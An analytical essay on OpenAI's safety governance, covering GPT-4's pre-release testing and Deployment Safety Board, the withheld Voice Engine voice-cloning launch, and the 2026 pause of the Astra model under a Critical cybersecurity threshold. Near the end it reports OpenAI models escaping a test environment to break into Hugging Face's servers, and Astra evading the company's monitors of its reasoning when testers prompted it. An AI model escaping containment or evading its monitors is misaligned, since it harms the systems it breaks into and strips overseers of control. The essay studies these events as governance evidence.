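The forecasters predicted how a delay would affect the race but did not recommend one, and OpenAI may have reasonably thought that the benefits of releasing GPT-4 outweighed the risk. It also published a prediction that made its decision look worse, which a company interested only in appearances would have left out. Even so, this decision is the best test of safety staff's influence that GPT-4 offers, because extra post-training made the product better as well as safer, whereas waiting six more months would mainly have helped competitors catch up. OpenAI seems to have declined to be cautious when caution had no commercial benefit.

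### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI also had an internal Deployment Safety Board, separate from its board of directors, that was meant to review models before release. It included people from Microsoft. If safety staff had a formal way to stop GPT-4, it was through the Deployment Safety Board.

At least once, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India, through Bing, without the safety board's approval. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman did not tell the directors about the test. He also told them in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one.

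The safety board may have withheld approval of the other two enhancements because it objected to them, in which case it was doing its job, or it may not have reviewed them yet. Either way, OpenAI's directors could not rely on what they heard about the safety board's decisions, and a partner could give the public access to the model without asking the board.

More evidence came out in spring 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. In a video deposition, Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. She said he was not telling the truth. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's chief lawyer, and found that his account did not match Altman's. According to *Ex-OpenAI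 CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, The New Yorker had identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4.

Murati testified that, to be safe, she made sure the board reviewed the model. Peters does not report what the board concluded or how long the review took. So the process worked in this case because a senior executive checked what the chief executive had told her, which a red-teamer or policy researcher would have found much harder to do.

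Murati gave this account under oath and had no obvious reason to invent it. But she was describing events from about two and a half years earlier, had since founded a company that competes with OpenAI, and was talking about a later model than the one released in March 2023.

Musk's lawyers also called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported that she and two other witnesses that day each suggested that the company was not properly fulfilling its mission. The jury rejected Musk's suit that May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its purpose as a charity, so the jury did not decide whether the company reviewed its models properly.

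### Testing time since GPT-4

OpenAI's written rules became stricter after GPT-4. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy from late 2023, staff score each model's dangerous capabilities. OpenAI wrote in May 2024 that it would not release a model scoring above "Medium" until safeguards had brought the score back down. A staff group called the Safety Advisory Group was to review the results and make recommendations before a release. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, cited this practice in a letter to Altman. More than 70 outside experts helped test GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, compared with about 50 for GPT-4.

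Testing time nevertheless shrank. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, whereas GPT-4's testers had months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That is plausible up to a point, since the company had already begun building automated tests for GPT-4, but such tests mostly check for dangers that someone has already thought of.

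OpenAI later released stronger models after only days or weeks of outside testing, which suggests that part of the wait for GPT-4 was a choice. It could have released GPT-4 in 2022 after similarly brief testing, though with worse tools and at greater risk. The written rules did not stop testing periods from getting shorter once competition increased.

### How much sooner could GPT-4 have come out?

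OpenAI had a usable version of GPT-4 well before March. Its employees were using the model for customer support, sales and programming by the launch, and Microsoft was willing to offer it to the public on 7 February. OpenAI could therefore probably have released it at least five weeks earlier. A release much before the middle of December is harder to imagine, because any company would have wanted to reduce the model's false statements, and OpenAI did so using feedback from users of ChatGPT, which only launched on 30 November.

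At a guess, OpenAI would have released GPT-4 one to three months sooner if it had cared only about having a product to sell. Safety staff were not responsible for all of that delay, some of which was due to the partners' preparations, computing capacity and whatever disorder Murati was complaining about.

The outside experts and Lowe's team raised specific problems, and OpenAI changed the model in response. That is better evidence of influence than anything known about Claude in 2022, but it shows influence over the model's behaviour rather than its release date. OpenAI has not said who chose to release it on 14 March, and there is no public record of a safety employee asking for a later date and getting it. The only known argument for a longer wait came from the forecasters.

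Most of this evidence dates from the time. OpenAI published the system card with the model, and Murati wrote her complaints while the company was preparing the release. But the card is OpenAI's own account of its diligence, written for a launch, and the company later cut its figure for the safety work by a quarter. The most believable parts of the card are the unflattering ones, such as OpenAI's admission that nobody had tested the final model for self-replication.

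## OpenAI's withholding of Voice Engine in 2024, and the model delays of 2026

Voice Engine uses a 15-second recording of someone speaking to read text aloud in a voice much like theirs. OpenAI announced it in March 2024 but did not put it on general sale. The company had already been using it in its own products for six months, so it was withholding only the ability to clone any voice a customer chose.

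OpenAI described the method that June in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). It had trained the model on recordings paired with transcripts, so the model learned which sounds a speaker would most probably make for a given text. To produce speech, the model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the result resembles how the person in the sample would have read the text. Because the model needs no extra training on that person, doctors in Rhode Island could restore the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour using a video from a school project, and a fraudster could imitate someone's voice using a clip from social media.

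### The launch that OpenAI called off

OpenAI first developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and showed it to policymakers in the summer of 2023. That September it used the model to give ChatGPT a voice, and in November it offered six preset voices to outside developers. It made the presets from samples by professional actors. OpenAI later wrote that it had restricted ChatGPT's voices this way because the technology posed new risks. That may be true, but a company without safety concerns would also have hired actors if it wanted a few pleasant voices for a chatbot.

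OpenAI next planned to let developers supply their own samples. According to All Global News' *OpenAI Voice Cloning Tool*, a reworded copy of a TechCrunch report from March 2025, a draft blog post named the product Custom Voices and gave a launch date of 7 March 2024. About 100 "trusted developers" would get access first, with priority for those whose uses had a social benefit or were innovative and responsible. OpenAI had set prices of $15 per million characters for standard voices and $30 for higher-quality ones.

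OpenAI postponed the announcement at the last moment. When it presented Voice Engine on 29 March, developers could not sign up, and only about ten that had worked with the company since late 2023 had access. OpenAI also no longer promised a wider launch, saying it would decide later "whether and how to deploy this technology at scale".

OpenAI had not given up on selling the product, however. AP's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone's voice* (2024) reported that the company had applied to trademark the name Voice Engine on 19 March, twelve days after the abandoned launch date.

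### Reasons and conditions

OpenAI gave its reasons for withholding Voice Engine in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024). It wrote that imitating people's voices carried serious risks, which were "especially top of mind in an election year", and that it was consulting governments, the media and others. Its partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. They could not build products that let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI put a hidden watermark in the audio to make it traceable, and monitored how partners used the system.

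It named two conditions for any wide release of such technology, by itself or others:

- **Voice authentication**, a check that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice.
- **A no-go list**, which would block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

OpenAI did not promise to release Voice Engine once it met these conditions. It urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity and wanted the preview to give society time to adapt. Its policy staff had defended the staged release of GPT-2 on similar grounds.

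The partners' work was mostly benign. One company used Voice Engine to translate videos while keeping the speaker's voice, and another used it to train health workers in Swahili and in Sheng, an informal language spoken in Kenya. Livox, which makes communication devices for people with disabilities, admired the voices but could not use them in its product because many of its customers lacked a steady internet connection. A year after the preview, Livox's chief executive had heard nothing about a public launch and had not paid for access.

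### Who changed the plan?

No public source names the people who called off the March launch, or the people who asked them to. The employee who spoke to the press, Jeff Harris, was on the product staff. *OpenAI built a voice cloning tool, but you can't use it… yet* (2024), techinewzz's copy of TechCrunch's report on the preview, quotes him as saying the company wanted to be sure that "everyone feels good about how it's being deployed". OpenAI's two posts about Voice Engine were unsigned, unlike the GPT-2 announcement, which seven people signed.

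In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's primary election, voters there received automated calls in a fake version of President Biden's voice. OpenAI must have known about those calls, and about the coming presidential election, when it was preparing to launch Voice Engine on 7 March, so neither can explain by itself why the company changed its mind so late. Speech Technology's *OpenAI Holds Off on Voice Cloning Tech for Now* reported that OpenAI pulled back as fears of misuse mounted, but not whose fears they were.

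Something inside OpenAI probably changed. A safety reviewer or a lawyer may have objected, or an executive may have had second thoughts after hearing from policymakers. The Deployment Safety Board could have reviewed the launch, but nothing public connects it with Voice Engine. An ordinary engineering delay is less likely, because it would have moved the launch date without removing the prices and most of the developers.

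### The election, the lawyers and the competition

The election may explain why OpenAI became cautious about Voice Engine in the spring of 2024, but it cannot explain why the caution lasted. If the election had been the main reason, OpenAI could have released Voice Engine soon after November 2024. In March 2025 the company still had no launch date. Neowin's *OpenAI announces next-generation audio models to power voice agents* reported that month that OpenAI was "exploring ways" to let developers bring their own voices.

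Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity explains more of the wait. A fake call from a politician would have embarrassed OpenAI far more than it would an obscure startup, and All Global News suggests that the company may have wanted to forestall investigations by regulators. Even a preset voice caused trouble in May 2024, when the actor Scarlett Johansson complained that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded like hers. VentureBeat recalled the dispute when OpenAI released new voice models the following year. Her complaint came too late to affect the decision in March, but it probably made OpenAI more reluctant to offer voice cloning.

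The AI company xAI shows how the law can limit such a product without safety staff's involvement. xAI lets customers clone a voice from a clip of up to two minutes. According to a June copy of its documentation on Tech Dev Notes (2026), it offers the service throughout the United States except in Illinois. xAI gives no reason in the documentation, but Illinois has an unusually strict biometric data law, which covers voiceprints and allows people to sue.

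Several startups were already selling voice cloning in March 2024, some of them to the general public, so OpenAI's restraint did little to protect people from fraud. Leaving the market to competitors was also only weak evidence of sincerity, because OpenAI's main business was ChatGPT and it could go on selling preset voices. Holding back Voice Engine probably cost OpenAI much less than holding back Claude had cost Anthropic.

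Safety staff may well have shared the lawyers' worries, and the two groups would have recommended much the same thing. OpenAI's advice to banks went beyond protecting itself from lawsuits, and seems to come from people concerned about fraud in general. But publishing advice takes little effort, and a company can do it whoever made the decision.

### Has OpenAI released it since?

OpenAI now lets some customers clone voices. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to a feature called Custom Voices, the name OpenAI had planned to use in March 2024. The company still limited it to eligible customers, citing safety.

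That was still the rule in late October 2026, when OpenAI's developer guide said that customers who wanted to clone a voice should contact its sales team. The speaker must first read out a fixed consent sentence in one of 16 languages, and OpenAI rejects the voice sample if it comes from a different person. An organisation can make at most 20 voices this way. Any developer can create a voice from a written description, such as "a calm, reassuring adult voice", but this does not copy a recording of anyone.

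The consent recording is close to the voice authentication that OpenAI named as a condition in 2024. The guide does not mention a no-go list, though it forbids impersonation. More than two and a half years after the preview, OpenAI had still not opened voice cloning to everyone. If it had held the product back only for attention, it would probably not have kept the restriction so long after the attention had gone. OpenAI therefore seems to have meant what it wrote, though this does not show who persuaded it to write it.

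### Astra and the Critical threshold

When OpenAI slowed work on a much more powerful model called Astra in August 2026, it cited a written limit, which it had not done when it withheld Voice Engine. The limit comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical level. A model is at the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI must "halt further development" of such a model until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

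A threshold strengthens safety staff's position in an argument because managers have already agreed what a worrying result means, so the evaluator does not have to persuade them that it matters. To go ahead after such a result, managers must dispute the measurement, show that the safeguards are good enough or break a published rule.

Managers still have most of the power. The Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decisions and can do so without the group. He also appoints the group's members, who are OpenAI leaders. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

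Management also makes the final decision on changes to the rule, after hearing the group's advice. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the list of tracked dangers. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported this as dropping mass manipulation and disinformation. The new text also allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without similar safeguards, as long as OpenAI said so publicly and stayed more careful than the competitor. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

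On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that tests and expert assessments had led the company to conclude the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI had to work out its response in a hurry. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements but let other work continue, which is less than the plain meaning of "halt". On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was at the Critical level and said that OpenAI had delayed parts of its development and release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, at first limiting the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers.

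The evaluators' finding could have delayed the release by at most about four weeks, from 7 August to 3 September. Nobody outside the company knows the original release date. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the timing as unclear even before the pause.

OpenAI had another strong reason to slow down. In July, its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped some training for two weeks. A few days before it announced the finding about Astra, one of its engineers told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. The company told her that the new safeguards were not a direct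 reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, but its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both the break-in and Astra as reasons for urgency. The post, published while Astra was still under review, also announced that OpenAI would revise the Preparedness Framework.

The release also showed the threshold's limits. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. The Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards that can withstand such behaviour but sets no level at which work must stop. OpenAI released the model and promised to keep investigating.

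### Staff who leave, and staff who are fired

Safety staff can also influence a company by threatening to leave. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, suggested in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. He is an outsider, and no researcher has publicly said they would have resigned over Astra. But OpenAI had reason to worry about losing more people, because it had recently lost its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, as well as Joshua Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who had both led safety work.

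The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the two sides agree that specialists in separate areas now do the work, but disagree about whether those specialists are still a team.

In October the news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the non-profit it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed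 OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to their letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI has not published what the three fired researchers allegedly disclosed, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. The firings came after Astra's release, so they cannot have affected it. But the three warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak openly, and a threshold is of little use if the people measuring are afraid to report what they find. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the letter's recipients included the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee, the bodies that are supposed to hear such concerns.

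### Mythos, the government and the case against waiting

Anthropic had restricted a model for similar reasons in April 2026, when it gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws. It released a safer version in June. Some critics dismissed the warnings about Mythos as hype, as others had with GPT-2. That became harder to argue after the Hugging Face break-in, though warnings about a real danger can still help advertise a model.

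A more serious objection, which Rowan Zellers had raised about GPT-2, is that delaying a public release can increase the risk. A company can still use a model it withholds, while defenders cannot use it to repair their systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. Anthropic's policy contains a related argument, that the world could become less safe if one careful developer paused while careless ones continued. These are good reasons to make models safer inside the company, as the Critical rule requires, and to give defenders early access. They are weaker reasons to release models quickly to everyone, because that would also help attackers.

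Governments now cause delays too. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, Lawfare reported in October 2026 in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of Astra's delay. But OpenAI knew that officials were working out how to review new models, and members of Congress had introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu.

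### The four questions for Voice Engine and Astra

| | Voice Engine | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Was a product ready? | Yes, with a launch date and prices | Nearly, but the planned date is unknown |
| Who raised the concern, and who could decide? | Nobody has said | Evaluators and experts raised it; the chief executive or his delegate had the final say |
| What other causes were at work? | Legal and reputational risk, the election | The Hugging Face break-in, political pressure |
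| Does the evidence date from the time? | The stated reasons do; the cancelled launch came to light a year later | Yes, but most of it comes from OpenAI |

If nobody at OpenAI had worried about misuse or its consequences for the company, about 100 developers would very probably have had Voice Engine in March 2024, and a wider release would have followed. The public evidence doesn't show how much of the decision to withhold it was due to safety staff rather than lawyers and executives. The evaluators' part in the Astra delay is much clearer, because OpenAI announced their finding and paused work within a day of it. They probably delayed the release by days or weeks rather than months, and the break-in had already frightened the company.
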